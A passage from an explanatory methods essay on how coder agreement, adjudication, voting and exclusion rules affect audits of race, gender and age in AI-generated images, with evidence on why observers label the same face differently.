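| Gisselbaek and colleagues | hospital executives | 1,200 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.670 | 0.605 |

Gender is easy to agree on partly because coders almost always choose between two labels. Even the lower kappa values don't necessarily mean that coders disagreed often. The 0.88 for US physicians, 93 percent of whom looked male, is consistent with coders agreeing on about 98 percent of the images, because the same rate of disagreement produces a lower kappa when one group dominates. The 0.82 from Raza and colleagues is harder to explain that way, since their images were more balanced. It implies that about one pair of labels in twelve differed. Their codebook included an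 "ambiguous" option for gender, which may have led to more disagreement.

Race has more categories than gender, and the boundaries between them are less clear. *Generative AI in Medicine* generated 1,900 pictures of physicians and kept 1,834 for its analysis of gender but only 1,719 for race, another sign that race is harder to code.

Reference photographs don't guarantee agreement. The coders of the patients and those of the hospital executives both used the Chicago Face Database, a collection of standardised photographs of real people, yet the kappa for race was 0.896 for the patients and 0.670 for the executives. The patient coders had first practised on a separate set of images and discussed them as a group. This comparison gives some support to Gisselbaek and colleagues' recommendation that future studies train their coders, but the two studies also used different images and categories.

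Agreement on age depends heavily on how the codebook divides age groups. Bui's coders sorted medical students into narrow bands (20–25, 26–30, 31–35, 36–40 and over 40), and three-quarters of the students were placed in the 26–30 band. With labels this unevenly distributed, a kappa of 0.28 corresponds to agreement on roughly 71 percent of the images. Bui and colleagues point out that age wasn't central to their hypothesis. Their finding that no student looked over 40 is probably sound, but the exact share aged 26 to 30 deserves little weight.

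Wiegand's coders used much wider age bands: children up to 19, adults from 20 to 60, and people over 60. Several of the diseases in the prompts mainly affect infants or the elderly, so many of the patients pictured probably looked well under 20 or well over 60.

Agreement can also be low for labels that aren't demographic. Bui's coders recorded whether each student was outdoors, in a hospital, in a classroom or in front of a plain background, and their kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.83 for race.

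In the ophthalmologist audit, the same two coders labelled 1,000 generated faces and 1,000 pictures found through search engines. For race, kappa was 0.88 in both sets. For age, kappa was 0.66 for the generated faces and 0.81 for the search results, although the coders agreed on 90 percent of the first set and 92 percent of the second. Of the generated ophthalmologists, 18 percent looked 50 or over, compared with 28 percent of those in the search results, and this difference alone accounts for roughly half of the gap in kappa.

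### Race kappas from 0.13 to 0.87

Agreement can vary as much within one study as between studies. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues (2024) used DALL-E 2 and Midjourney 5.1 to generate 1,200 portraits of anesthesiologists, 100 per model for each of six jobs. Three coders labelled the portraits. Kappa for race, calculated separately for each of the twelve sets, ranged from 0.13 for DALL-E 2's heads of department to 0.87 for Midjourney's obstetric anesthesiologists.

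Kappa was lowest for DALL-E 2's department heads, whom the coders labeled White 96.0 percent of the time, more than in any other set. But kappa was highest for the set with the second-highest White share, 91.6 percent, so a lopsided mix of images can't fully explain the differences in kappa.

If kappa compared White with non-White, a rough estimate from the published figures puts chance agreement at about 92 percent for the department heads and 85 percent for the obstetric anesthesiologists. The two kappas then imply that pairs of coders agreed on about 93 percent of the heads and 98 percent of the obstetric anesthesiologists. With 98 percent agreement, kappa for the heads would have been about 0.74, and with 93 percent agreement, kappa for the obstetric anesthesiologists would have been about 0.57. The mix of images and the coders' disagreements therefore both contributed to the difference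 between the two kappas.

Three coders each labeled 100 images, so 4 percent non-White is about 12 of 300 labels. A kappa of 0.13 is consistent with those 12 labels being spread over about ten people, none of whom looked non-White to all three coders. DALL-E 2's department heads were overwhelmingly White, but the coders did not consistently agree on which ones were exceptions.

Agreement on the age of the same department heads was even worse, with a kappa of 0.04, and here no single label dominated. The coders put 41 percent of the heads in the 40–60 band and 57 percent in the over-60 band. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would match about 50 percent of the time, and the coders' labels matched about 52 percent of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that most of these department heads looked over 60, but much better evidence that they seldom looked under 40, since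 the coders used that label only 1.4 percent of the time.

### Figures that don't fit together

Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) generated 1,800 images of critical care physicians for *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, and two of the researchers coded the sex and race of everyone pictured. They report that the coders disagreed on less than 3 percent of images and that kappa ranged "from 0.44 to 9.87". Kappa cannot exceed 1, and the paper's table gives the highest value as 0.87, so 9.87 is evidently a typing error.

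The kappa of 0.44 is a more serious problem because it implies much more disagreement than the reported 3 percent. Choi and colleagues give one kappa for each of six sets of 300 images, without stating whether it measures agreement on sex or on race. The lowest, 0.44, is for Midjourney's images of physicians for adult patients, of whom 9 percent looked female and 43 percent looked non-White. It implies that the coders disagreed on roughly 28 of the 300 images if it is for sex, or roughly 82 if it is for White versus non-White. A rate of 3 percent would be 9 images. All six kappas imply disagreement above 3 percent, whichever attribute they describe, so the percentage and the kappas can't both be right if they refer to the same labels.

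It matters which attribute the 0.44 refers to. Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in race between this set of images (43.3 percent non-White) and the actual workforce (45.6 percent), a gap of 7 images out of 300. If the coders disagreed about the race of 82 people, the close match could easily result from how they settled those cases. The researchers call disagreement "minimal" in their results section, but their kappas better fit their limitations section, where they describe agreement on the adult images as weak to moderate and advise caution about subgroup differences.

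The agreement figures in the study by Raza and colleagues are also hard to interpret. According to the main text, at least two coders reviewed each image, but according to the appendix, the kappas cover four coders who each labelled the dataset. The researchers don't state whether the kappa of 0.74 for race covers all seven labels available to the coders or only the three that appear in the results. The coders also agreed more on whether an image matched an occupational stereotype (0.88) than on gender (0.82), even though judging the example stereotypes, a male CEO and a female nurse, involves judging gender.

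### Averages over unrelated questions

Some researchers average agreement over several attributes, not all of them demographic. In the ophthalmologist audit, the average kappa for generated images was 0.92 across seven attributes, with a range from 0.66 to 1.0. Four of the attributes were whether the person wore glasses, a stethoscope, scrubs or a white coat, and kappa for each of those was at least 0.94. The researchers published all seven values, and the average for gender, race and age alone works out to 0.85.

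*Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* reports only one agreement figure, an overall rate above 95 percent for 4,400 images and five attributes. If this is an average across the five attributes and the coders reached 99 percent on four of them, agreement on the fifth could have been as low as 79 percent.

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, studied how image generators depict transgender, non-binary and other non-cisgender people. Six coders labelled 984 images, but most images had only one coder. Two of the six also coded the same batch of 100 images. Krippendorff's alpha for that batch averaged 0.8 across all the questions, ranging from 0.56 for whether the image contained a flag to 1.00 for whether it contained a person.

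Ungless and colleagues conclude that the images lack ethnic diversity, based on answers to the question "Is anyone non-white?" They give no alpha for that question, so it could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.00. The check also covered only two coders, and the other four may have interpreted "non-white" differently. The design partly protects the study's main comparisons, because each coder received a balanced mix of prompts and generators. One coder's habits would therefore have affected the images of trans and cisgender people about equally.

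The most puzzling figures come from Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*. They used an AI model to label 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations and checked its labels against those of three student coders on 1,200 of the images. The coders reached 91.4 percent agreement, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.912. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply:

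Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.914 − 0.912) / (1 − 0.912) ≈ 0.02

Chance agreement of 2 percent is extremely low. If coders use "female", "male" and "unknown" about as often as each other, they will agree by chance at least a third of the time. Chance agreement of 2 percent would require at least 44 possible answers, all equally common.

The answer format explains at most part of this. The coders looked at sets of ten images of one occupation, all from the same generator and in the same type of setting, and answered 23 questions about each set as a whole instead of labeling people one at a time. For each question, they gave a category and used a slider from 0 to 10 to show how common it was. If answers counted as agreeing only when both the category and the slider position matched, chance agreement would be lower, but the coders would then have been unlikely to reach 91 percent. Most questions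 had a short fixed list of answers, though a few, such as those about clothing and tools, let the coders write their own descriptions and so had many possible answers.

More likely, Kolli and colleagues put the answers to all 23 questions into one calculation. The formula would then count "warm", a description of an image's colours, as a possible answer to a question about someone's gender, making chance agreement look much rarer than it was. If coders would agree by chance on half the answers to a typical question, pooling 23 questions would reduce the calculated chance agreement to 50/23, or 2.2 percent, almost exactly the implied figure. With chance agreement of 50 percent, 91.4 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.83.

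Kolli and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for the same coders. With 91.4 percent agreement, that kappa implies chance agreement of about 22 percent, so they can't have calculated both coefficients in the same way from the same answers.

Even a kappa of 0.83 would not be comparable with the kappas from the other audits, because coders can agree that most of ten dancers look female while disagreeing about one or two of them. The categories also include weather, camera angle, gender and skin tone, but not race.

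## What happens to the images on which coders disagree?

Researchers need one label per person to calculate an audit's percentages, so they have to decide how to handle images on which coders disagreed. For the 1,200 hospital executives, coders disagreed about race 176 times and about age 226 times. Most teams discuss the cases, ask another person to decide, take a vote or leave the images out. A few keep all the labels. The choice can change a result by several percentage points, often to the disadvantage of the group whose faces are hardest to classify.

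### Talking it over

In *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* and the studies by Choi and colleagues and Raza and colleagues, coders labeled images independently and then discussed their differences until they agreed. Gisselbaek and colleagues also had a third person compare the two coders' spreadsheets to find disagreements, which the team tracked to learn which kinds of image were hard to classify.

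Discussing disagreements is a good way to catch slips. The single disagreement about a hospital executive's gender, for example, was probably a typing mistake. Discussion also shows where coders have understood a rule differently, such as whether someone with grey hair and smooth skin counts as over 50.

Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, used discussion mainly to improve their codebook. They had 101 long interviews with people at think tanks and government research units. The lead researcher and an undergraduate assistant coded the same transcript separately, compared the results, and dropped, merged or redefined the codes that had confused them. They then tried the revised codebook on a different transcript, and repeated the process through 11 transcripts. Using new material each time matters because coders may remember the answers to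 cases they have already discussed.

Campbell and colleagues also distinguish reliability, which means that coders working alone choose the same code, from "intercoder agreement", which means that they can settle their differences by talking. Their final codebook of 60 codes had moderate reliability and high agreement, so the agreement result alone would make the codes seem much easier to apply than they were.

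Coders who talk until they agree will always reach 100 percent agreement, but this doesn't show that another pair would have chosen the same labels. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to the measures in a program for coding documents, warns that settling uncertainties by consensus makes agreement "deceptively higher". He gives the same warning about coders who are close acquaintances, have had thorough but undocumented training, or have a stake in the result. Many image audits have at least one of these problems, because the coders are also authors. So researchers have to measure agreement on the labels coders chose before any discussion. Choi and colleagues report under 3 percent disagreement but a kappa as low as 0.44. These odd figures would make sense if the team counted disagreements only after settling the easy ones, though they don't report doing so.

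The coder who prevails in a discussion isn't always the one who read the face more accurately. *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) gives examples from Halpin's own teams. When a senior researcher and a medical illustrator coded patient interviews together, the illustrator often deferred to the researcher. In another project, coders gave way on one passage to win support on another, and they rarely wrote these trades down. Neither Halpin nor Krippendorff trusts a negotiated consensus, though they disagree about a good deal else because Halpin doubts that coder agreement is a sign of quality in interpretive research at all.

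Halpin's examples are recollections about interviews, and there seems to be no experiment on how groups settle disputed race or gender labels. The nearest evidence is the psychologist Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s, which Halpin cites. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. On those trials, people repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, even though the right one was obvious, and did so much less often when they could write their answers privately. A face that could be White or Latino has no obvious label, so I expect coders to give way at least as easily. Halpin's remedies include comparing anonymous labels before the discussion, having each coder write down reasons beforehand, and asking one person to argue against the prevailing view.

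Knowing the hypothesis could also sway coders as they discuss a disagreement, but the effect on a large audit is likely to be small. Suppose 100 of the 176 race disagreements about hospital executives were between White and some other label, and the coders settled two-thirds of them as White instead of half. That would add 17 White executives, or 1.4 percentage points. In a small audit, the same bias could change the result. Raza and colleagues had only ten DALL-E 3 images of teachers for each prompt. The plain prompt produced one Black teacher and no White ones, and the diversity instruction produced no Black teachers and one White one, so settling a single label differently would change either finding.

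### A third person decides

For *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, two authors coded the images without seeing each other's labels, and a third author settled every disagreement. The third author decided the age group of 102 generated people and 78 people from search engines. A study of AI-ranked software engineers, discussed later, also used two coders and a third author.

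The third author's decisions on the 102 disputed people could have moved the share of generated ophthalmologists who looked under 50 (82 percent) by up to 10 points and the share from search engines (73 percent) by up to 8, so the gap between the two partly depends on one person's judgement. The generated ophthalmologists would still have looked younger than the real workforce if the third author had judged all 102 people to be 50 or over, because at least 72 percent would have counted as under 50, compared with 45 percent of real ophthalmologists in Canada.

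The researchers don't state whether the third author saw the first two labels. An adjudicator who sees "White" and "Latino" will probably pick one of the two, but might have chosen "Middle Eastern" from the picture alone. An adjudicator who also knows who gave which label may side with the more senior colleague. To prevent both kinds of influence, a team can send the adjudicator the disputed images without any labels, mixed with some that the coders agreed on.

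How much an adjudicator helps depends on why the coders make mistakes. Let the right label be the one that most people in a large, varied panel of viewers would choose. Suppose each coder mislabels 30 percent of one group's faces, always as White, and that the coders' mistakes are independent. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Both coders are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the faces. They agree, so the adjudicator never sees these.
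- They disagree on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent. An adjudicator with the same error rate gets 30 percent of these wrong, or 12.6 percent of all the faces.
- The final error rate is 9 + 12.6 = 21.6 percent.

That is better than 30 percent, but it is a small improvement given the added work of a second coder and an adjudicator. Even a perfect adjudicator would still leave the 9 percent.

Independent mistakes are the favourable case. If all three people misread the same faces, the two coders agree on every image, nothing goes to the adjudicator, and the error rate stays at 30 percent. In an intermediate case, all three misread one face in five, and each coder makes independent mistakes on 12.5 percent of the rest, which again gives each coder an error rate of 30 percent.

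| Mistakes in this group | Coders agree on | Errors left after adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| all independent | 58% | 21.6% |
| partly shared | 82.5% | 23.4% |
| all shared | 100% | 30% |

With the same error rate per coder, the more the coders agree, the less an adjudicator can correct.

### Voting

A majority vote among three coders also leaves 21.6 percent of errors in the independent case, because the third vote matters only when the first two differ. The practical difference is that all three people label every image, nobody knows in advance which images are difficult, and no one has special authority.

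In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) used this method with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid an average of $12 an hour. Three workers labelled each image after seeing 37 example faces with labels. Naik and Nushi had run a pilot and excluded workers whose labels were poor. If at least two workers agreed, their label became what the paper calls ground truth. If all three differed, the image was labelled "unclear" and left out.

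Three workers choosing between two gender labels always produce a majority, but they can split three ways on race, which had seven labels, and on age, which had four. If one worker labels a face Latino, another Middle Eastern and a third White, the study excludes it. If two workers label a face White and one labels it Latino, the study counts it as White, and the final percentages don't show the disagreement.

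Larger panels reduce independent errors further. With a panel of nine, the size Sufian and colleagues used, a 30 percent error rate per coder falls to about 10 percent after the vote. But voting only helps if individual coders are usually right. If the coders differ from the wider public in some relevant way and 60 percent of them misread a group's faces, a panel of three gets 65 percent of those faces wrong and a panel of nine gets 73 percent wrong.

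Majority voting can also distort the counts when no coder is wrong. Suppose a third of viewers see each of 100 faces as Latino and the other two-thirds see it as White. A panel of three would on average record 26 of the people as Latino, and a panel of nine only about 14. The count gets closer to zero as the panel grows, which is a serious drawback for an audit meant to measure what viewers see.

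Majority voting can produce a description that no coder gave. In *EmergencyBias* (2026), an audit of generated emergency scenes, three AI models label each person, and a majority vote decides gender, age and skin tone separately. Suppose one model records a young dark-skinned woman, the second an older light-skinned woman and the third a young light-skinned man. The final record is a young light-skinned woman. This matters when counting young light-skinned women, but not when counting all women.

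Sometimes a team removes a disagreement by merging the labels that caused it. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face datasets, three people without special training voted on gender and sorted faces into the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale. They rarely all agreed on types III and IV, so the team combined the two. That is reasonable if the study makes no claim about the difference between them.

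### Leaving images out

*Generative AI in Medicine* uses the strictest rule. Four medical residents classified DALL-E 2's pictures of doctors in 19 specialties, and a label counted only if all four agreed on it. Otherwise, the researchers classified the pictured doctor as "other or unknown". They removed images with a missing or heavily obscured face.

The share of generated images whose race was labelled "other or unknown" ranged from 3 percent for radiologists to 46.4 percent for psychiatrists. The residents labelled 21.6 percent of the generated psychiatrists White, compared with 53.3 percent of real ones, but the White share would be 68 percent if everyone in the unknown group looked more White than anything else. The labels are therefore not enough to tell whether DALL-E 2 depicts too few or too many White psychiatrists. For the radiologists, the same calculation puts the White share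 between 75 and 78 percent.

The researchers tested the gender results for statistical significance but chose not to test the race results, because the race classification was too uncertain. I think they were right. A significance test measures the uncertainty from having only 100 images per specialty, but it treats every label as correct. With nearly half the psychiatrists unclassified, a small p-value would have been misleading.

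Since Latino wasn't one of the race options, the "unknown" group presumably also includes people whom all four residents saw as Latino.

Leaving out disputed images makes the remaining labels more often right, but it changes the proportions whenever one group is harder to code than another. Suppose a generator produces 800 faces that look White and 200 that look Latino, so the correct Latino share is 20 percent. Coders always recognise the White faces, but each coder independently mislabels 30 percent of the Latino faces as White.

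| Procedure | Images with a final label | Labelled Latino | Latino share |
|---|---|---|---|
| one coder | 1,000 | 140 | 14.0% |
| two coders and an adjudicator, or majority of three | 1,000 | 157 | 15.7% |
| two coders, disputed images dropped | 916 | 98 | 10.7% |
| four coders, only unanimous labels kept | 850 | 48 | 5.7% |

Dropping the disputed images gives a worse estimate than using a single coder, although only 18 of the 916 remaining labels are wrong. All 84 dropped images show people who look Latino. The unanimous rule leaves only two wrong labels in 850 but gives the worst estimate of all. An audit that used it would report that the generator hardly ever shows Latino people, even though the coders agreed on every image in the analysis.

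Replacing the images doesn't solve this. For the ophthalmologist audit, the researchers replaced any image with an unclear subject or indistinct features, which kept the total at 1,000 per set. This makes sense for a blurred picture, but if a team generated new images until it had 1,000 on which its coders agreed, the Latino share in the example would still be 10.7 percent, and readers couldn't tell from the total that any images were missing.

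Exclusions can remove whole occupations from a study. Naik and Nushi left out prompts whose images consistently hid the face, such as those for photographers, whose cameras covered their faces. This probably does little harm to the other results, because the exclusions didn't depend on how coders judged a face.

### Keeping every label

*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) converted the coders' labels to numbers and averaged them instead of choosing one. All three authors labelled the gender, skin colour and age of 1,224 portraits, which they had generated using prompts such as "portrait of a friendly person" with varying adjectives. For skin colour, "darker" counted as +1 and "in-between" as 0, so an image with two "darker" labels and one "in-between" scored 0.67.

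Averaging suits skin colour, on which the three coders agreed least, with kappas from 0.54 to 0.64. An average can reflect disagreement that a vote would discard, but not always. Three coders who all choose "in-between" produce the same score of 0 as three who choose "lighter", "in-between" and "darker". Similarly, an average gender score near the middle for a set of images could mean equal numbers of men and women or many androgynous faces. Averaging also needs ordered categories, so it doesn't work for race, where there is no midpoint between Black and Asian.

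Fraser and colleagues dropped an image from the main analysis if even one of the three coders saw no visual cue to an attribute, for example because the subject faced away or had purple skin. This excluded none of DALL-E 2's images for gender but 11 percent of Stable Diffusion's for age.

For race, researchers can keep every label by splitting each face among the categories its coders chose. A face with two "White" labels and one "Latino" label adds two-thirds to the White total and one-third to the Latino total. The 100 faces that a third of viewers see as Latino would count as about 33 Latino people, however many coders there were. This method doesn't correct coders' mistakes, so in the example with 800 White and 200 Latino faces, the Latino share would be 14 percent, the same as with one coder.

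### Estimating each coder's error rate

A simple vote gives careful and careless coders the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight coders by how accurate they seem to be. They illustrated it with anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients before surgery. Their model assumes that every item has a true but unobserved category, and that each coder's probability of choosing a given label depends only on that category. For example, a coder might have a 40 percent chance of labeling a Latino-looking face White.

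Neither the true categories nor the error rates are known, so the procedure estimates them in turn:

1. Start with a guess at each image's category, such as the majority label.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how common each category is and how often each coder confuses one with another.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability of each category for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

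In step 3, the probability that image *i* belongs to category *j* is proportional to

p(j) × P₁(label 1 | j) × P₂(label 2 | j) × P₃(label 3 | j)

where p(j) is the share of images in that category and each further term is the chance that a coder would give the label they gave if *j* were the true category. Suppose 20 percent of the faces look Latino and the rest look White. Coders A and B each call 40 percent of the Latino-looking faces White and recognise 95 percent of the White-looking ones. Coder C recognises 90 percent of the Latino-looking faces and calls only 1 percent of the White-looking ones Latino. A and B label a face White, and C labels it Latino. For Latino, the product is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0288. For White, it is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0072. The face therefore has an 80 percent probability of being Latino-looking, although the vote was two to one for White.

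The method needs more coders than most audits have. With two coders and two categories, the labels provide three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of one category and two error rates for each coder. With three coders there are seven of each, which is just enough. Rare categories remain difficult because six Latino-looking faces, for example, provide very little evidence of how a coder labels such faces.

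The basic model also assumes that coders make mistakes independently, given the true category. If all the coders misread the same faces in the same way, the model treats their shared reading as correct and overestimates their accuracy. It can detect a coder who often differs from the others, but not a bias they all share.

### What researchers should report

Content analysts have complained about poor reporting for decades. In *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002) reviewed 137 articles. According to Campbell and colleagues, only 69 percent of these contained any information on coder reliability. Researchers who audit images often report a kappa and say that the coders resolved disagreements by consensus, but readers need more than that to judge the result.

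Readers need to know how well the coders agreed before reconciliation, separately for each attribute and for the categories that the results use. Hayes and Krippendorff say the images used to measure agreement should be a random sample of those in the study, or close to one. Readers also need to know how many labels changed and in which direction, which a table of first labels against final labels would show. In the earlier example in which every disagreement involved the Latino label, the final number of Latino people could be anywhere from 4 to 26 out of 200, depending on how the coders settled their disagreements.

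A report should name whoever settled the disagreements, or at least describe their role, and state whether they knew the hypothesis and had seen the first labels. If the team left images out, the report should give the number for each prompt or occupation, because excluding 3 percent for one and 46 percent for another can by itself create a difference between their results. The main percentages are easy to recalculate under another rule, such as counting all disputed people as White and then none of them.

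If researchers published every coder's labels, readers could apply a different voting rule, calculate agreement for a single category, or fit a model like Dawid and Skene's. Raza and colleagues released their data, but the format they describe has only one field for gender and one for race, so readers cannot tell which images the coders disagreed on.

Fraser and colleagues did not release their labels because they didn't want to help anyone categorise real people. A large set of faces labelled by race or gender could be used to train a system that does so. Coders may also be concerned, since in a team of three it is easy to work out who assigned which label. A team with these concerns can still publish a table of how often each pair of coders' labels occurred together, for each generator and prompt. The table contains no faces, but it is enough to calculate kappa and see which groups the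 coders confused.

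## Why do people see different races and genders in the same image?

Two coders can follow the same codebook and still see different races in the same face. Generated images alone can't show why, because nobody can ask the people in them how they identify. Researchers have learned more from records of real people and from experiments in which they changed the clothes in a picture but not the face.

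### Strangers' labels for real people

In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011) had eight coders judge the race of 1,919 orthodontic patients from Albuquerque, New Mexico. The coders were staff or students in an anthropology department. They had no training and relied on their own experience of the people around them. They saw each patient's photographs, name and address, and could choose more than one race. At least two coders judged each patient.

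For the 1,521 patients to whom both coders gave a single race, agreement was 96 percent for African Americans, 94 percent for European Americans and 75 percent for Native Americans. When one coder chose "Native American", the other chose "Hispanic American" 21 percent of the time. These figures exclude patients for whom at least one coder chose several races, where agreement was only 66 percent.

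The coders also marked the cues they used. They agreed most often on the importance of names, especially for patients they considered Asian or Hispanic. For African Americans, they relied more on facial features and hair. They tended to agree that skin colour was informative only when they thought the patient was European American, presumably because someone with darker skin could belong to any of several groups. Generated faces have no names, so coders in an image audit lack the cue that these coders found most useful for Asian and Hispanic patients.

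The orthodontist's records didn't include the patients' own answers about race, so Edgar and colleagues could measure agreement but not accuracy. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, clerks and clinicians recorded a patient's race by observation until 2003, after which the department asked patients. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* (Sohn, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) compared the two records for 966,152 people.

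| Race the patient reported | Patients | Staff had recorded the same race | Staff had recorded "White" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 730,331 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| African American | 177,541 | 94.0% | 5.4% |
| Hispanic White | 39,330 | 83.0% | 12.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 13,025 | 35.3% | 47.3% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 3,459 | 31.8% | 58.2% |
| Hispanic Black | 2,466 | 26.6% | 3.4% |

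Overall agreement was 95 percent, but White and African American patients made up 94 percent of the sample. Staff recorded more American Indians as White than as American Indian, and the same was true of Asians and Pacific Islanders. They recorded nearly half of the Hispanic Black patients as Hispanic White.

The third column shows sensitivity, the share of a group's members labelled as members. Specificity, the share of non-members labelled as non-members, was 99.9 percent for both American Indians and Asians or Pacific Islanders. Staff seldom put anyone in those groups by mistake but missed about two-thirds of the people who belonged there.

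Appel, Edgar and colleagues (2023), in *Error and bias in race and ethnicity descriptions in medical examiner records*, compared the labels that New Mexico's death investigators gave 1,811 people with the descriptions that relatives gave. The investigators missed Hispanic identity in 25.6 percent of the cases where relatives reported it, and wrongly added it in only 1.95 percent of the others. Some of the misses may have come from haste, because investigators had to tick a box to record someone as Hispanic, and an empty box meant "not Hispanic". Appel and colleagues suggest that investigators may also default to White when they are unsure. An image codebook can avoid the empty-box problem by making coders choose an answer every time.

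Coders can judge a person's appearance as most people would and still get the person's race wrong. For example, most strangers might take the same American Indian veteran for White. Identity can also change. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of US census data in which 6.1 percent of respondents reported a different race in 2010 than in 2000.

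### What a suit or a uniform changes

The rest of a picture can affect the race coders see in a face. Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) tested this with clothing in *Looking the Part*. They used software to create 16 faces and changed each one in 13 steps from White to Black, altering only the features that differ on average between the two groups. They then dressed the faces in business clothes or a janitor's uniform. Each participant saw half of the faces in each outfit, and the researchers varied which faces had which outfit, so any difference in the race labels between outfits had to come from the clothes.

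In the first experiment, 34 students pressed a key for "White" or "Black" as quickly and accurately as they could. The janitor's uniform made "Black" more likely, with a coefficient of 0.18. This coefficient is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing "Black" over "White", so its size in percentage points depends on how people already see the face. If a share *p* of people would call the face Black, the uniform changes that share by approximately

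0.18 × p × (1 − p)

The change is largest when *p* is one half, where it is 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. For a face that 90 percent of people call Black, it is 1.6 points. Clothing mattered more for ambiguous faces in the experiment, and this formula alone would produce that pattern.

With only 34 students, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 8.7 points for the most ambiguous faces. A second experiment with 21 students gave a coefficient of 0.26, or at most 6.5 points. These students answered by moving a mouse to one of two buttons, and the researchers recorded its path. When students labelled a face in a janitor's uniform "White", the mouse tended to curve slightly toward "Black" on the way. This suggests that the uniform influenced them even when it didn't change their answer.

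Clothing probably had a real but small effect in these experiments. Both groups of students had to answer quickly, so a coder with time to study a picture may be less affected.

There seems to be no direct replication. The closest study is Phạm's master's thesis, *Navigating a Racial Middle* (2024). Phạm edited a photograph of one racially ambiguous man to give him lighter or darker skin and either a suit or a construction uniform. Each of 502 White Americans saw one version and judged whether he looked more White or Black, and more Asian or Latino.

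| Version of the photograph | "Latino" rather than "Asian" | "Black" rather than "White" |
|---|---|---|
| lighter skin, suit | 33% | 4% |
| lighter skin, construction uniform | 32% | 5% |
| darker skin, suit | 45% | 37% |
| darker skin, construction uniform | 74% | 34% |

When the man had darker skin, the construction uniform raised the Latino share by 28 points and hardly changed the Black share. Phạm reports that the uniform significantly increased Black categorisation, but that result comes from a six-point scale running from "definitely White" to "definitely Black". When he had lighter skin, the uniform mainly made people less certain that he was White. That lower certainty would have made almost no difference in an audit that records one label per person.

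Phạm tested only one face, so the 28 points may not apply to other faces. The uniform may also have suggested a particular job, not just low status, since many Americans associate construction work with Latino men. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about their janitors.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that status affects perceived race. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) compares the race that employers recorded for 330,000 Brazilian workers with the workers' self-reported race and election photographs, which were available because all of them had run for political office at some time. Among workers with the same measured skin tone, employers were 10 percentage points more likely to record university graduates as White than people who hadn't finished high school. The pattern also appeared among workers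 with the same self-reported race in the same firm and occupation. But employers knew these workers in person, and may have responded to speech, hair or features that a skin-tone measurement doesn't capture.

The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who also worked on the janitor experiments, found a similar pattern in the United States. According to an article from Stanford University, people were more likely to be seen as White if they were married or lived in the suburbs, and less likely if they were poor.

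### When the prompt chooses the clothes

Image generators usually show janitors in uniforms and chief executives in suits, and these clothes may affect which race coders see. Even if a generator used the same faces for both jobs, coders might record more Black janitors than Black executives. The auditor would then wrongly attribute the difference to the generator instead of the coders' stereotype.

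For Black and White labels, this can explain only a small part of the large gaps many audits report. Even if one face in five were as ambiguous as possible, a 4.5-point shift on those faces would change the overall result by less than one point. But if Phạm's 28-point difference held for one face in five, the Latino share would change by almost six points.

Auditors can reduce the effect by cropping each picture to the face. But a crop that removes a suit collar may also remove hair, which coders use to judge both race and gender, and a small face in a wide scene may become too blurred to code. Cropping also changes what the label measures. If people see a builder as Latino partly because of his hard hat, an audit of what the public sees should count him as Latino, and cropping to his face would produce the wrong label. Cropping makes more sense for testing whether a generator gives different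 faces to different occupations.

An auditor can measure the effect of clothing by having some coders label the full pictures and others label the cropped ones, but would need about 1,900 independent labels of ambiguous faces in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4.5-point shift. An audit with 100 images that finds no difference is therefore only weak evidence that clothing has no effect. Image editing offers a more direct test, because an auditor can put the same generated face in both outfits, as Phạm did with a photograph. However, editing software may also alter the face, so someone has to check the results.

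### Knowing what the prompt asked for

Knowing the prompt also gives coders expectations about the image. The words "a criminal" or "a surgeon" can activate a stereotype without a picture, and the stereotype may then affect how the picture looks. *Social Categorization* (Freeman and Chwe, 2024), a review of how people sort one another into groups, describes an experiment in which people perceived a face's skin as darker when they knew that the person was Black.

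Death certificates are a more realistic example, because the people who fill them in may know how someone died. Edgar and colleagues cite a comparison of medical examiners' race labels with relatives' descriptions. The odds of being labeled Native American were 2.9 times as high for people who had died of cirrhosis, a liver disease often linked to alcohol, as for other people. Homicide victims had 2.4 times the usual odds of being labeled African American.

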